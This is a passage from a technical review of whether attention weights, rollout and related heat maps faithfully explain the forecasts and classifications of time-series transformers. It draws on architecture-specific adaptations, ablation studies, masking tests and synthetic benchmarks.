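and the decomposition subtracts a moving average. With an average over three steps, the middle position keeps 2/3 of its own value and −1/3 of each neighbour's. These numbers sum to zero, so the matrix for the whole layer no longer contains shares. The trend, meanwhile, reaches the forecast by a separate path. An attribution for individual hours has to come from gradients or from changing the input.

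### Encoder-decoder models

In an encoder-decoder forecaster, the encoder processes the past and the decoder produces the future steps. The decoder's tokens attend to each other and, through cross-attention, to the encoder's final vectors. With 168 past hours and 24 future ones, the cross-attention matrix is 24 by 168. It isn't square, but its one row per forecast hour removes the output-layer problem if each forecast comes from its own token.

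The columns refer to the encoder's final vectors, not to the original inputs. Suppose there are two past tokens, whose rollout rows in the encoder are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The 6 pm forecast gives them cross-attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Tracing these weights back gives

- past token 1: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5
- past token 2: 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5

so a threefold difference in the cross-attention map disappears. With the usual allowance for the residual connection, each past token gets 0.25 and the remaining 0.5 goes to the decoder token's own input. That input might be a known covariate, such as the hour of day. If it is a placeholder, half of the score belongs to something that holds no data.

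Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) did the equivalent for attention flow in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Their network connects the encoder's final layer to every decoder layer, and they compute the maximum flow from each input to the token that makes the prediction. They suggest merging layers or grouping tokens to limit the computation. Because computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, combining 168 hourly tokens into 28 six-hour blocks would reduce it by a factor of about 1,300.

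### Causal decoders

In a causal decoder such as TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The last token's vector produces the next prediction, so the output position causes no difficulty. However, the earliest tokens are visible to the most queries, which creates the bias that Abnar and Zuidema warned about.

With causal attention, rollout favours early tokens even when each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. With three tokens, the attention rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After two such layers, rollout gives the last token's row as 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 12 layers it is 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, so the oldest token gets nearly all the credit. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that the bias towards early positions strengthens with depth regardless of content, and finds that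 a smaller attention window reduces it.

One correction is to divide each score by a baseline, the score that even attention would give. If a two-layer model's last row is 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, the ratios are 0.94, 1.69 and 0.68, and the second token stands out. This matches Metzger and colleagues' requirement for attention flow in decoders that equal attention should give every token the same score, regardless of position. In a deep model, however, the baselines for recent tokens are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies small errors.

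The correction also changes what the score measures. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* notes that the mask causes the model to use early tokens more often in its computation, so part of the bias is in the model itself. The ratio therefore no longer shows how much each patch contributed, only which patches received more than the mask alone would give them.

*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) applied rollout to a two-layer causal transformer for time series. It used I + A without halving it, which multiplies every score by four and leaves the ranking unchanged. The formula doesn't correct for position, but this matters less than it would for a heat map because the paper used the averaged matrix to estimate the number of dimensions in the model's memory, not to rank individual readings.

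The Dobrushin coefficient is also a poor check for causal models. Because the first token can attend only to itself, the coefficient depends mainly on how much the other tokens attend to the first few positions, as Rola points out.

### Attention over time and over variables

Chronos-2, the successor to Chronos, alternates attention along the time axis with attention across series. *Understanding axial attention in TSFMs through single location regression* (Pantea and Dieuleveut, 2026) lists TabPFN-TS and Toto as pretrained forecasters with the same arrangement, which reduces computation. For 21 variables and 42 patches, attention between all 882 tokens takes 777,924 comparisons, while the two-axis version takes 55,566.

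Rollout can be adapted by writing each attention step as an 882 by 882 matrix, with zeros wherever two tokens can't attend to each other, and multiplying the matrices in the order the model applies them. If the model attends across time before it attends across variables, last week's temperature reaches today's demand only through today's temperature token. A high weight on today's temperature in the map across variables may therefore reflect last week's temperature, so that map shouldn't be read alone.

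Pantea and Dieuleveut studied mathematically whether such restricted attention can pick out a single important patch. In their model, the tokens in a grid are random noise, and one token, at an unknown position, has its average shifted in a fixed direction. The target depends only on that token, plus noise of variance ε². The predictor has to find the token by its shift and then extract the relevant number from it. They proved that a simplified two-axis attention layer with the right parameters can do this. On a grid of fixed size, the layer's error approaches ε², the lowest possible, as the shift grows and the sharpness of attention along the time axis (the factor that multiplies its scores) shrinks towards zero. The shift has to grow fast enough that its product with the sharpness on each axis increases without limit.

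They also replaced attention along the time axis with fixed weights βⱼ, one per patch position. Whatever calculation follows, the mean squared error is then at least

ε² + γ² (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ γ²βⱼ² / (γ²βⱼ² + Σₖ≠ⱼ βₖ²))

where pⱼ is the probability that the informative token is at position *j* and γ² is its variance. With five equally likely positions, equal weights and γ = 1, the bound is ε² + 0.8, so the predictor misses at least 80% of the variance it could have explained. A fixed filter over time can't follow a signal that moves. It follows that, in this setting, a user who plots only the attention across variables leaves out a selection that the prediction needs.

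Even if suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. The proof that it does requires special starting values and an attention sharpness below a certain limit. An earlier analysis of one-axis attention needed no limit on sharpness. In simulations on a five-by-five grid of tokens, the predictor found the right direction at a sharpness of 0.01 but not at 0.03 or above. The shift in these simulations was 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, a far clearer signal than most real anomalies.

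The theory covers one layer with shared keys and a smooth function in place of softmax, without residual connections or normalisation. Pantea and Dieuleveut call its implications for full models qualitative, and they cite an experiment in which the pretrained Chronos-2 didn't always identify simple links between a target and its covariates. In principle, therefore, two-axis attention can isolate one patch of one variable, but a sharp spot on a Chronos-2 map still needs testing.

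### Shifted windows and models without attention

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared explanations of four models that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They applied rollout to a Vision Transformer but not to Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, shifts the windows between layers, and progressively merges patches. Swin has no summary token, and they argue that its windowed attention matrices define no global path between tokens.

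Any single attention matrix in Swin connects only positions within the same window, but the shifts connect the windows over several layers. A user could link positions across the merging steps as in Informer and average the final rows as in a mean-pooled model, but the result would rest on so many approximations that avoiding it was sensible. Jia and colleagues instead used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. On the wafer images, Swin's last stage had only a two-by-two grid of positions, so its explanation started from four cells.

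The faithfulness test blanked pixels in order of attributed importance and averaged the predicted class's probability, so lower scores are better. The Vision Transformer with rollout scored 0.211, and the three other models with Grad-CAM scored 0.432 to 0.525. But RISE, which runs a model on thousands of randomly masked inputs and needs no access to its internals, scored about 0.1 on all four. A method that is compatible with a model's design is therefore not necessarily the best one available. When pixels were blurred instead of blanked, the order of the models reversed.

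Gradients pass through all the designs above, from a chosen forecast value back to the readings. They treat discrete selections as fixed, so they don't capture how a changed reading could alter which queries Informer selects or which lags Autoformer keeps. Relevance propagation with constant attention weights also works for these designs, because sparse, lag-based, cross-, causal and two-axis attention all produce weighted sums of values. Informer's max-pooling needs an extra rule that passes relevance to the winning value. Autoformer's trend subtraction also needs an extra rule, and it can produce large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

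Forecasters without attention include linear models such as DLinear and convolutional ones such as TimesNet. In a linear model, each reading's contribution is its coefficient times its value, so no approximation is necessary. For convolutional models, the user can use gradients, occlusion or random masking.

| Architecture | Usable method | Needed change |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder with a summary token | Rollout, using the summary token's row | Check the residual weight; keep special tokens until the final plot |
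| Encoder that averages its final vectors | Rollout, using column totals | None for the output, but the scores are the same for every forecast step |
| PatchTST | Rollout with weighted rows, or relevance propagation | Weight rows by their signed contribution to one forecast step |
| iTransformer | Rollout over variables, using the forecast variable's row | Add gradients for scores over time |
| Informer | Gradients or relevance propagation; rollout only roughly | Fill missing rows with even weights; bridge the shortened sequences |
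| Autoformer | Lag weights for delays; gradients for individual hours | Show lags as a bar chart; add a relevance rule for the decomposition |
| Encoder-decoder with cross-attention | Cross-attention multiplied by encoder rollout; attention flow; gradient-weighted attention | Trace past tokens to the input; separate placeholders from data |
| Causal decoder (TimesFM) | Rollout, using the last token's row | Compare with the scores from even causal attention |
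| Two-axis attention (Chronos-2) | Rollout on the full grid, or relevance propagation | Combine both axes in the model's own order |
| Shifted windows (Swin) | Grad-CAM or random masking | Report the coarse resolution of the final stage |
| Linear model (DLinear) | Coefficient times reading | None |
| Convolutional model (TimesNet) | Gradients, occlusion or random masking | Choose a reference or replacement value |

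## How much do time-series transformers depend on attention?

Rollout and other methods based on attention weights can only explain a forecast if the weights affect it. If replacing the weights with equal ones leaves the forecast unchanged, then the differences between the weights, which a heat map shows as dark and pale cells, did not affect the forecast. The dark cells might still fall on the hours that matter, but checking this would require a different test.

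The earlier example with Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday shows how this can happen. The three values were 0.1, 3 and −1, and the residual path added 2.

| Weights in Wednesday's row | Attention output | After adding the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.71 | 2.71 |
| Equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.70 | 2.70 |
| Identity (0, 0, 1) | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Zero (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |

Replacing the attention weights with equal ones turns a heat map with one very dark cell into a flat one, yet changes the result by only 0.01. Setting the weights to zero removes attention's whole contribution. Researchers have tried all these replacements on real forecasters, and the outcome depends on which one they use and whether they retrain the model afterwards.

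### Training a forecaster without learned attention

Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, trained forecasters whose attention matrix they had replaced in one of four ways:

- A zero matrix leaves only the residual connection and the FFN, so tokens never exchange information inside the transformer.
- An identity matrix also keeps tokens apart, but retains the value matrices, so the model loses fewer parameters.
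- A uniform matrix gives every token the same average of all the values.
- A fixed trainable matrix lets the model learn unequal weights, but applies the same ones to every input.

In the opening comparison, PatchTST's mean squared error was 0.277 both with and without attention. The detailed results cover five datasets and four horizons, and the error with zero attention was equal to or lower than the original in all 20 combinations. On ETTh1, which contains hourly readings from power-grid equipment, the error at a horizon of 96 steps was 0.384 without attention and 0.404 with it. On two other datasets, electricity consumption and road traffic, zero attention did slightly worse than the original, while uniform weights and fixed trainable weights did about as well as the original.

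These results may make the models without attention look better than they are. Another table in the same paper gives the standard PatchTST an error of 0.383 on ETTh1, and 0.163 instead of 0.174 on ETTm2, a related dataset with a reading every 15 minutes. The settings may differ, but compared with those figures, removing attention would not reduce the error on ETTh1 and would raise it by about 7% on ETTm2. The detailed tables for iTransformer repeat PatchTST's results digit for digit, including the standard deviations, so they don't count as separate evidence. Pathformer, another forecaster, does have its own results, and at 96 steps its errors with and without attention were within about 3% of each other on all four datasets.

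Liang and colleagues also lengthened PatchTST's patches until a single token held the whole lookback window. The only attention weight is then 1 whatever the input, but the error hardly changed.

### Low attention to events

Liang and colleagues tested whether attention picks out clearly relevant inputs by building a synthetic series from a sine wave, noise and a triangular bump every 80 steps. The height of each bump depended on a state, and the next state depended only on the current one, so a good forecaster would use the latest bump to predict the next one. PatchTST received 336 steps as 21 patches, four or five of which contained part of a bump. The distribution of attention weights was nearly the same for these patches as for the rest.

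However, the model had not learned the rule either. For bumps in state 3, it often predicted the height that belongs to state 1. A model that doesn't use the bumps should give them little attention, so the flat map could accurately reflect a model that forecasts poorly. To show that attention maps miss what a prediction depends on, the experiment would need a model that predicts the bumps correctly. It does show that training failed to make attention pick up a dependency designed to suit it.

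Liang and colleagues blame the embedding, which in most forecasters is a linear map and may not give attention useful features to compare. But they tried convolutional and nonlinear embeddings and concluded that these didn't solve the problem.

### Removing attention from a trained model

A model trained without attention can learn other ways to do the same job. Retraining without attention is therefore a good test of whether the task requires attention, but a poor test of whether a particular trained model uses it, which is what someone explaining a forecast needs to know.

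Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, tested PatchTST both with attention removed after training and with attention left out from the start. They used eight forecasting datasets, a horizon of 96 steps and three training runs per dataset. A knockout, which sets the output of every attention sub-layer in the trained model to zero, raised the mean error by 14.4%, from 0.2305 to 0.2636. Training without attention gave a mean error of 0.2352, only 2.0% above the full model. *RAM* (2024) had earlier tested attention-free forecasters. On the seven datasets the two papers share, the attention-free PatchTST's error was on average 2.2% higher than the full model's in *RAM* and 2.3% higher in Kim and Kim.

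The averages combine very different results across datasets. The knockout raised forecast error by 34.8% on weather data but only 0.3% on ETTh2, another set of hourly readings from power-grid equipment. With retraining, the change in error ranged from a 5.4% increase on traffic data to a 2.6% decrease on exchange rates.

Kim and Kim repeated the knockout with the FFN, and then with two other architectures, iTransformer and CATS. In CATS, a learned query for each future patch attends to the past patches.

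| Model | What attention connects | Cost of removing attention | Cost of removing the FFN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | Patches of one variable | 15.7% | 35.1% | 0.45 |
| iTransformer | Variables | 18.5% | 14.0% | 1.32 |
| CATS | Future patches to past patches | 132.8% | 6.1% | 21.9 |

PatchTST's error increase is 15.7% here because the table averages the percentage increases, whereas 14.4% is the increase in the average error. The figure for CATS follows from its design, in which cross-attention is the only path from the input to the forecast. Without it, the forecast cannot depend on past values.

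The comparison between PatchTST and iTransformer is more informative, but it isn't controlled, because PatchTST received 336 past steps and iTransformer 96, and their attention connects different things. The order of the two ratios stayed the same whichever dataset Kim and Kim left out, but results on individual datasets were often the opposite of the overall pattern. PatchTST depended more on attention than on the FFN for electricity and traffic, and iTransformer depended more on the FFN for four of the eight datasets. Removing attention from iTransformer lowered its error on exchange rates by 1.6%.

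### What the FFN does instead

Kim and Kim also used probing to find where in the model useful features appear. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. If a probe can predict a property from the vectors after a component but not before it, that component has made the property available in a simple form. The main properties tested were a patch's variance, its roughness from one step to the next, and how evenly its power spreads over frequencies. Each probe sorted patches into four equally large groups, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

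In PatchTST's first layer, attention raised the probes' accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the FFN raised it by 20.4. With attention knocked out, the FFN's gain rose to 27.4 points, about equal to the two earlier gains combined. This is likely because a patch already holds the 16 readings needed to compute its variance. The FFN can square and combine those readings, whereas attention, once its weights are computed, only adds up linear transformations of the tokens.

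Kim and Kim stress that probing doesn't measure dependence. On ETTm2, attention added only 0.2 points to the probes' accuracy, but removing it raised the forecast error by 11.4%. When they gave PatchTST tokens of a single reading, attention added more to the probes' accuracy than the FFN did (10.9 points against 2.3), but removing the FFN still damaged the forecasts more on all four datasets tested. Erasing individual properties from the vectors and measuring the damage gave inconclusive results, so it remains unclear whether the forecasts use these properties at all.

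The paper lists other limits. The knockout gives later layers inputs unlike any in training, so part of the 14.4% may reflect this mismatch rather than the loss of useful information. The experiments did not vary the lookback length or the number of layers, and the paper leaves pretrained forecasters to future work.

### Mixing and pattern

Liang and colleagues also experimented on a trained PatchTST. They added noise to the query-key products before the softmax, and blended the resulting weights with equal ones:

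A = (1 − α) · softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k + noise) + α/T

Here T is the number of tokens. At α = 1, every weight is 1/T, whatever the input. They report that even this caused no noticeable damage, while disturbing the FFN in a similar way raised the error considerably. (The same settings needn't disturb two different components equally, so this says more about attention than about the contrast with the FFN.)

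One group found that a trained PatchTST hardly depends on its attention weights, and the other found that it loses 14.4% without attention. The two results are compatible because equal weights, unlike zero weights, still give each patch an average of the whole window. Later layers may rely on that average without any patch having to count more than another.

Results for Timer, a pretrained forecaster that Liang and colleagues included in their replacement experiments, separate the two effects. The numbers are mean squared errors:

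| Attention weights in Timer | Electricity | Traffic | ETTh1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.368 | 0.166 |
| Equal | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.365 | 0.172 |
| Identity | 0.155 | 0.397 | 0.382 | 0.174 |
| Zero | 0.154 | 0.394 | 0.393 | 0.171 |

On the electricity dataset, setting attention to zero raised the error by 0.021, while using equal weights raised it by only 0.002. About 90% of the benefit of attention therefore came from mixing itself and about 10% from the specific weights. On traffic, the split was about 82% to 18%. On weather, the two replacements did about equally badly, so this distinction doesn't explain all the results.

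Equal weights do not always work either. For Lag-Llama, another pretrained forecaster, they raised the error on solar power from 0.381 to 0.489, while zero attention gave 0.387. Mixing all the tokens equally was worse than not mixing them, which suggests that the choice of weights mattered on solar power. But on a series of airline passenger numbers, equal weights reduced the error from 0.118 to 0.069.

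For PatchTST, the explanation is likely but unproven. Neither group applied both equal and zero weights to the same trained models across the eight datasets, and the knockout barely reduced performance on some of them. PatchTST's output layer also combines all the patches, which probably explains why retraining without attention reduces performance so little.

### A check for any model

The difference between mixing and pattern suggests a check that a user can run before drawing a heat map:

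1. Run the trained model on a few hundred windows and save the forecasts.
2. Replace every row of attention weights with equal weights over the tokens it can attend to, in all layers and heads at once, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the run with each head's average matrix over many windows in place of its actual one.
4. Repeat it with zero attention for comparison.

The second run removes all differences in attention between tokens. The third keeps the attention pattern common to all windows, such as attending to values from 24 hours earlier, and removes the differences specific to each window. The third run is meaningful only if a given row and column of the attention matrix represent the same thing in every window.

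| Forecast with equal weights | Forecast with the average matrix | What a heat map could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Nothing, because the weights make no difference |
| Changes | Hardly changes | A general habit of the model, with one map for all windows |
| Changes | Changes | Possibly this forecast |

Comparing the forecasts themselves is better than comparing their errors. If demand turns out to be 30 gigawatts, forecasts of 31 and 29 have the same error, even though replacing the attention weights has moved the forecast by 2 gigawatts. The published experiments mostly report errors averaged over a test set, so they could miss such changes. They could also miss a few unusual windows, such as holidays, in which the weights matter a lot. Checking the largest changes as well as the average would help reveal these windows.

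The check can detect real dependence on attention in image models. When Liang and colleagues set all the attention weights of a trained Vision Transformer to equal values, its accuracy at sorting small photographs into ten classes fell from 89.8% to 33.4%. Accuracy was 82.1% when they changed only the first four of its eight layers, and 44.2% when they changed only the last four. If the check changes a forecaster's output, repeating it layer by layer can show which attention maps are worth examining.

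A clear change shows that the attention weights matter collectively, but it doesn't validate the heat map. Showing that the darkest cells mark the most important inputs requires testing the individual scores. Some of the change may also come from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, although substituting an average usually disrupts them less than substituting zero.

An attention map that looks sensible still needs to be checked, as a study of single-cell biology models shows. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) selected the attention heads that best matched known regulatory links between genes. Giving the top five or top ten equal weights had no effect on the model's performance, but removing 20 random heads reduced it. The heads that looked most meaningful were therefore less important than heads chosen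 at random.

### Pretrained forecasters and their heads

The harm from removing attention also depends on which heads are removed. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) removed parts of five pretrained forecasters by setting those parts' outputs to zero. They tested four of the models on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 144,000 series. The fifth, the original Chronos, was too slow for GIFT-Eval, so they tested it on simulated chaotic systems.

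To choose the heads, they looked only at the parameters, not at any data. For each head, they multiplied the query matrix by the transposed key matrix and computed the stable rank of the product, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest one:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Singular values of 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 3, while 3, 1 and 1 give 1.22. A head with a low stable rank compares tokens mainly on one or a few features, which can produce sharply focused attention. A head with a high stable rank may do little more than smooth over the whole window. In many of the layers that mattered least, removing heads with a high stable rank first did less harm, though not consistently.

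| Model | Removed | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | 28% of heads and 2 FFNs | 6.12% |
| Toto | 29% of heads | 3.54% |
| Toto | 43% of heads | 10.10% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 28% of heads and 6 FFNs | 4.24% |

The middle layers were the most dispensable, and the first and last mattered most. This fits two studies of the layers' internal representations. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) found blocks of layers with similar representations, and *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) found that only a few layers in each of eight time-series models changed the representation much.

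A model can still need attention even when many of its heads can be removed. When Bao and colleagues removed the same share of heads at random from TimesFM's middle layers, the forecasts could lose their structure completely. In Chronos, some heads attend sharply to one earlier stretch of the series, which the model then copies into its forecast. Removing about a third of the heads, starting with the most diffuse, left the copying intact, but removing a single sharp head could stop it. Equal weights couldn't replace such a head, because averaging the whole window doesn't reproduce one stretch of it. For these sharp heads, the attention pattern probably matters, and the head's map shows where the copied stretch is.

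Dispensable heads are a problem for methods that average over heads. Suppose a layer has twelve heads and 42 tokens, and one sharp head gives a token a weight of 0.9 while the other eleven spread their attention evenly. The average weight on that token is 0.097. If the eleven diffuse heads are dispensable, the average mostly describes heads that the forecast doesn't need. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* says that in language models, the few critical heads may still give faithful explanations even though most heads are removable. It also reports that some heads with readable patterns were dispensable, so a user has to find the critical heads by intervening on them rather than by inspecting their patterns.

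### Classification

Nearly all of this evidence comes from forecasting, and much of it from the same few benchmarks. Liang and colleagues say further study is needed on whether attention degenerates in the same way in classification. One reason to expect differences is the output layer. *QUEST* (2026) describes a widely used code library whose standard transformer classifier joins all the token vectors, much as PatchTST does. A version that classifies from a single summary token did consistently better on a set of multivariate classification tasks.

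In a classifier that predicts from a summary token, information from the series can reach the prediction only through attention. The token starts as the same learned vector for every input, so without attention the model would assign every series to the same class. Removing attention would therefore sharply reduce accuracy in any such classifier, as it does in CATS, even if a plain average of the tokens were enough to classify well. Testing whether the attention pattern matters requires replacing the learned weights with equal ones.

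*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) tests an unusual classification model that receives labelled example series along with the series to be classified. The full model averaged 81.3% accuracy. Without attention between the examples and the new series, it largely lost the ability to apply the examples' labels. But that attention carries information about which label goes with which kind of series, so its importance doesn't justify an attention heat map over time steps. The experiment also removed this attention instead of giving it equal weights, so it can't show whether the model needs a particular pattern of attention weights or only needs information from the examples to be mixed in.

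## Do high attention scores mark the inputs that the prediction depends on?

Replacing all the attention weights with equal ones shows whether a forecast depends on the weights as a whole. A heat map implies something more specific, that the inputs in its dark cells mattered more than those in its pale ones. Researchers test this in five main ways. They mask inputs in order of their scores, remove attention weights, compare the scores with a known answer in synthetic data, compare them with other attributions, or randomise the model's parameters.

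### Masking inputs by rank

A masking test replaces the inputs with the highest attention scores and measures how much the prediction changes. It needs a control that replaces the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

Suppose an invented model forecasts demand from four past readings, A = 5, B = 6, C = 10 and D = 12:

0.4A + 0.4B + 0.1C + 0.1D = 2.0 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 1.2 = 6.6

The model's attention map ranks readings A and B highest, and they have the largest coefficients. The four readings form only six pairs, so the control can average over all of them. Mean demand in the training data is 5.

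| Replacement value | Change after masking A and B | Average change over all six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Mean (5) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With the same model and attention map, the attention ranking passes the test when inputs are masked with zeros but fails when they are masked with means. Input A happens to equal the mean, so replacing it with the mean has no effect. The two versions of the test compare the forecast with different baselines, no demand for zeros and ordinary demand for means.

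Replacing the inputs with noise or a segment sampled from another day avoids a fixed replacement value, but the result then depends on the draw. If the sampled values for A and B are 8 and 9, the forecast rises by 2.4. If they are 8 and 3, the two changes cancel and the forecast stays at 6.6. The experimenter therefore has to average the size of the change over many draws. A sampled segment is usually more realistic than noise because its readings are consistent with each other, but it may not match the readings on either side, and the model could react to the jump at the boundary.

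*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) is software for testing explanations of time-series classifiers. It replaces inputs with values drawn from the random process that generated the series, rather than with zeros or means, which can both carry information. These values are realistic, but the method requires synthetic data because nobody knows the exact process behind real measurements.

Their faithfulness measure also takes into account the size of the scores, not just their ranking. It masks many subsets of the inputs and correlates each subset's total score with the resulting change in the output. An attribution that ranks the inputs correctly can still do badly if its scores exaggerate the differences between them.

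### Removing weights from a single layer

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) applied Serrano and Smith's test to CVTA, their forecaster for irregularly timed measurements such as those taken in intensive care. The test zeroes chosen attention weights and rescales the rest. It suits CVTA well because the model has one attention layer with one head, and each token describes one named variable. No earlier layer mixes the variables, so the weight on a bicarbonate token, for example, refers only to bicarbonate.

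Each token combines a variable's latest reading, the time since that reading, and the slope between its last two readings. One attention branch passes on the readings and another passes on the slopes. The forecast is the predicted variable's latest reading plus the outputs of the two branches.

Joshi and Hauskrecht tested attention weights on intensive-care records with 37 variables. For every prediction, they removed either the three highest or the three lowest weights in each branch. The model's normal mean squared error was about 0.0023. Removing the top three weights raised it by 0.0417 (95% confidence interval 0.0415 to 0.0420), while removing the bottom three changed it by about −0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful to the predictions.

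The forecasts clearly depended on the weight given to the top three variables. But this is weaker evidence for the ranking than the contrast suggests, because removing a weight close to zero cannot change much, whatever variable it belongs to. Rescaling also changes the remaining weights more in one condition than in the other. In one of the paper's examples, a blood lactate forecast, the three highest weights add up to 0.495, so removing them would roughly double every other weight and give the model a mixture that may never have occurred in training. Removing three tiny weights would leave the others almost unchanged.

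Some of the increase in error may therefore come from the distortion rather than the missing information. With the top three weights removed, the error was about 0.044, roughly four times that of the worst of the 13 competing models in the paper. Joshi and Hauskrecht report no control that removes three random variables. A stricter control would remove lower-ranked variables with the same total weight as the top three, so that the rescaling was equally strong.

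The increase in error also varied widely between the predicted variables. The error for oxygen saturation rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996, while the error for ALT, a liver enzyme, rose only from 0.0025 to 0.0036. The average result is therefore a poor guide to how much the weights matter for any one variable.

The test also leaves out how CVTA computes its weights. It uses the identity of the predicted variable, the time since each variable's last measurement, and whether there are enough measurements to give a reading or a slope. The readings themselves affect only the values that the weights multiply. Two patients measured on the same schedule therefore get identical weights, even if one has a lactate level of 17 and the other has a level of 1.

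In the lactate example, Joshi and Hauskrecht chose a moment when lactate was dangerously high and gave clinical reasons for the variables that received the most attention, such as the link between lactate and bicarbonate in the blood's acid balance. The reasons are plausible, but a healthy patient measured at the same times would have produced the same attention map, so the map does not reflect the high lactate.

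The forecast in that example was 21.33. The latest lactate reading supplied 16.96 of this, or about 80%, through a direct path to the output. The first attention branch added 4.13 and the second added 0.24. Lactate's attention weight was 0.165, below bicarbonate's 0.221, but the attention scores describe only the correction that the branches add to the latest reading.

The experiment changed the attention weights but not the readings, so it didn't measure how the forecast responds to the inputs. Measuring that would require replacing each variable's readings in turn, which raises the problem of choosing replacement values. In CVTA, such a test would isolate the effect of the readings fairly well, because changing a reading without changing its timing doesn't change any attention weight.

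### Known answers in synthetic series

Experimenters who create a synthetic series know which inputs its rule uses, so they can check an attribution against those inputs. Ismail and colleagues (2020) did this for saliency methods, which score each variable at each time step, for example by its gradient. They found that the methods confused important times with important variables. For example, a method might identify the right hour but give high scores to every variable recorded in that hour.

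One remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores each time step as a whole, then scores the variables within it, and multiplies the two scores. If 6 pm scores 0.9, and temperature and humidity at 6 pm score 0.8 and 0.1, their final scores are 0.72 and 0.09. A variable stands out only if both it and its time step score high.

Höllig and colleagues later built a benchmark on the same kind of data. It has 60 synthetic datasets with one variable and 60 with several, all with series 50 time steps long. They added a constant to a known region for one class and subtracted it for the other, so that region held the information about the class. The region could be a large block, a few time steps, a few variables or a block that moved.

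The benchmark used two measures of how well the scores matched the relevant region. If the region has four cells and three of them are among the four highest-scored cells, rank accuracy is 0.75. If the four cells together hold 40% of the total score, mass accuracy is 0.40. Mass accuracy was lower than rank accuracy on average, so the methods often found relevant cells but assigned much of the score to other cells.

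All the methods did worse with several variables than with one. Rescaling did not help consistently. For series with one variable, it improved the mass accuracy of plain gradients but worsened that of GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over several reference points. None of the newer methods was better overall than the plain gradient and masking methods. But the benchmark used convolutional and recurrent classifiers, with no transformers or attention scores, so its results are not direct evidence about attention maps.

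A faithful attribution can also score badly against a ground-truth region. When the experimenter adds the same constant to every cell in a block, a classifier may need only a few of those cells to identify the class, and a faithful attribution would then leave out the rest. Höllig and colleagues kept only classifiers with more than 90% accuracy, so the models probably used information from the region, but not necessarily all of it.

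### Why agreement between methods proves little

Many papers check an attention map by comparing it with another attribution, as Jain and Wallace did with gradients. The four-reading forecaster shows why agreement is weak evidence. Replacing one reading at a time with the mean changes the forecast by 0 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.7 for D. Integrated gradients with the mean as the reference point give the same scores, because in a linear model both methods multiply a reading's coefficient by its distance from the mean.

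With zero as the replacement and the reference, both methods give scores of 2.0, 2.4, 1.0 and 1.2. The methods still agree, but A and B now score higher than C and D, the reverse of the earlier result. They agree because they use the same reference, so their agreement doesn't show that the reference suits the question.

Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Attention ranks A and B above C and D, which matches the second set of scores but contradicts the first, even though the model is the same in both cases. Comparing attention with masking gives stronger evidence than comparing it with another untested attribution, because masking measures how the model actually responds when an input is replaced. However, the result still depends on the replacement value.

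### Randomising the model

The last of the five tests replaces the trained parameters with random ones and recomputes the attribution map. If the map barely changes, it reflects the architecture or the input rather than anything the model learned. This can happen with rollout in a causal decoder, where the mask raises the scores of early tokens whatever the parameters are.

An attribution can pass the test without being faithful. In Biccari and colleagues' age predictors, the rollout scores passed because training made the scores much less even, but they ranked the inputs quite differently from gradient-based scores.

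A random model would be a useful control for the study in *Transformer-Based Characterization of Criticality in Directed Percolation* (Dou and Li, 2026). Directed percolation is a simple model of spreading, in which activity passes to neighbouring sites with probability *p* and either dies out or persists. Dou and Li trained a multi-layer transformer to tell whether a simulated run came from below or above the critical value of *p*. Each token held the state of all the sites at one time step.

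They applied rollout and summarised its scores wⱼ by an "attention centre", C = Σⱼ j·wⱼ, which is the average time step *j* weighted by attention. As *p* increased, the centre moved to later steps, most rapidly near the critical value. Extrapolating to an infinitely large system with one spatial dimension gave a critical value of 0.6409, close to the reference value of 0.6447.

The centre of the attention scores could rise with *p* even if the model attended to every step equally, because runs with a low *p* tend to die out early. Attention spread evenly over T steps has its centre at (T − 1)/2, which is 5 for a run of 11 steps and 13 for a run of 27. A rise with *p* therefore doesn't by itself show that attention picked out the physically important moments.

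Dou and Li acknowledge this effect of run length and say the rise may reflect both longer runs and a shift of attention within them. Computing the same curve for a model with random parameters, or dividing each centre by (T − 1)/2, would help separate the two. Dou and Li leave masking or otherwise changing the input for future work, so the experiment doesn't show that the most-attended steps determined the classification.

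### Attention and activation patching in a three-layer classifier

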